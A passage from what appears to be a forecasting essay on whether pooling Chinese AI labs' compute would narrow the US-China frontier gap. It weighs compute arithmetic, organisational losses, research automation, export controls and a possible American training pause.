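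A single large Chinese site could do a run of that size. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If Horinger's 81,000 H100 equivalents worked at 40 percent of that speed, they would finish 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. At 20 percent, a more cautious guess for Huawei chips, they would take about ten weeks. Horinger serves many customers, so no lab is likely to get all of it, but Beijing could reserve one site for a few weeks without merging any labs.

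The main obstacle to matching a frontier model may therefore be knowing how to train it, which takes many experiments to learn. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If knowledge is the main obstacle, pooling chips for one huge training run would achieve less than the five-month example suggests, and pooling them for experiments could achieve more. The calculation would then depend most on the exponent.

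Extra compute is also worth fewer months of progress when algorithms improve faster. If they improve tenfold a year instead of sixfold, 2.1 times as much compute is worth 3.9 months instead of 5.

AI systems that do research themselves need chips to run on as well as chips for their experiments, so automation should make research depend more on compute. If the exponent on compute rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the merged project in the example does research 45 percent faster before organisational losses, which must exceed 31 percent before its pace falls. Some of those losses should also shrink. A lab where AI agents do most of the experiments suffers less when a few engineers leave for a competitor, though it may suffer just as much if the wrong person chooses the agents' tasks.

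But automation also shortens every period in the calculation. If it doubles the pace of research everywhere, pooling chips gains only two and a half months, and in the first example the gain runs out after 11 months instead of 22. A three-month disruption would then lose as much progress as a six-month disruption does now. To help much, a merger would have to happen before research speeds up, or at least go very smoothly.

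Outsiders can't easily tell how much AI is accelerating AI research. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Chinese labs have published nothing comparable. If American labs automate more of their research because their models are better, the gap could grow for reasons that have little to do with how China organises its labs.

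### What a forecaster should change

A forecast should model a merger as a delay, a jump and a new rate of progress, each with its own uncertainty, rather than simply making China faster. The jump should depend on which lab would otherwise lead and how many compatible chips it would gain. The new rate could be higher or lower than the old one. A forecaster with no strong view on organisational losses could reasonably centre the estimate on the old rate, with a wide range on both sides.

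A forecaster who gives a merger a 20 percent chance and expects it to narrow the gap by five months would reduce their expected gap by only one month. Existing measurements of the gap disagree by more than that, so better estimates of unreleased American models would improve most forecasts more than a better theory of Chinese mergers would. A merger matters more in forecasts of extreme outcomes, such as China overtaking the United States, though five months alone would not close a six-month gap.

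An announcement from Beijing would be weak evidence that the jump had happened. Better evidence would be a joint training run, a rise in the leading lab's share of domestic chips, or rival labs dropping their own flagship models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate their compute. Similar figures from Chinese labs would let forecasters estimate k from data instead of guessing it.

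Forecasters should also allow for the risk that a merger prompts Washington to tighten export controls. Losing a quarter of its usable compute would set the project back by about two months of algorithmic progress, and losing just over half would cancel the gain in the example. But Washington has fewer easy ways to tighten controls than it had a year ago. It has already restricted overseas data centres, and Parekh reports that Nvidia stopped all sales to China in November. The remaining targets are mainly memory and chipmaking equipment, where new controls would take longer to affect the labs.

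The United States could also consolidate in response. In AI 2027, seizing competitors' data centres would raise the leading American company's share of world compute 2.5-fold. By the same formula, it would gain about six months, slightly more than China did in the example. American labs would have less trouble with mixed hardware but would risk the same organisational losses.

A less visible American response, giving up on a possible slowdown, might matter more. Kaplan was answering a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that labs agree not to train models beyond certain limits until they can understand and monitor them well enough. Such a slowdown could narrow the gap more than any merger would. If American labs paused for six months while Chinese labs kept going at full speed, a six-month gap would close. It would probably close more slowly than that, because Chinese labs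 would have no newer American models to learn from, so tilmanr and Schaeffer think forecasters should ask how fast China could advance on its own. News of a merged Chinese project would make a pause much harder to defend in Washington. If the merger prevented a six-month pause that would otherwise have happened, China would lose more ground than it had gained by pooling chips.
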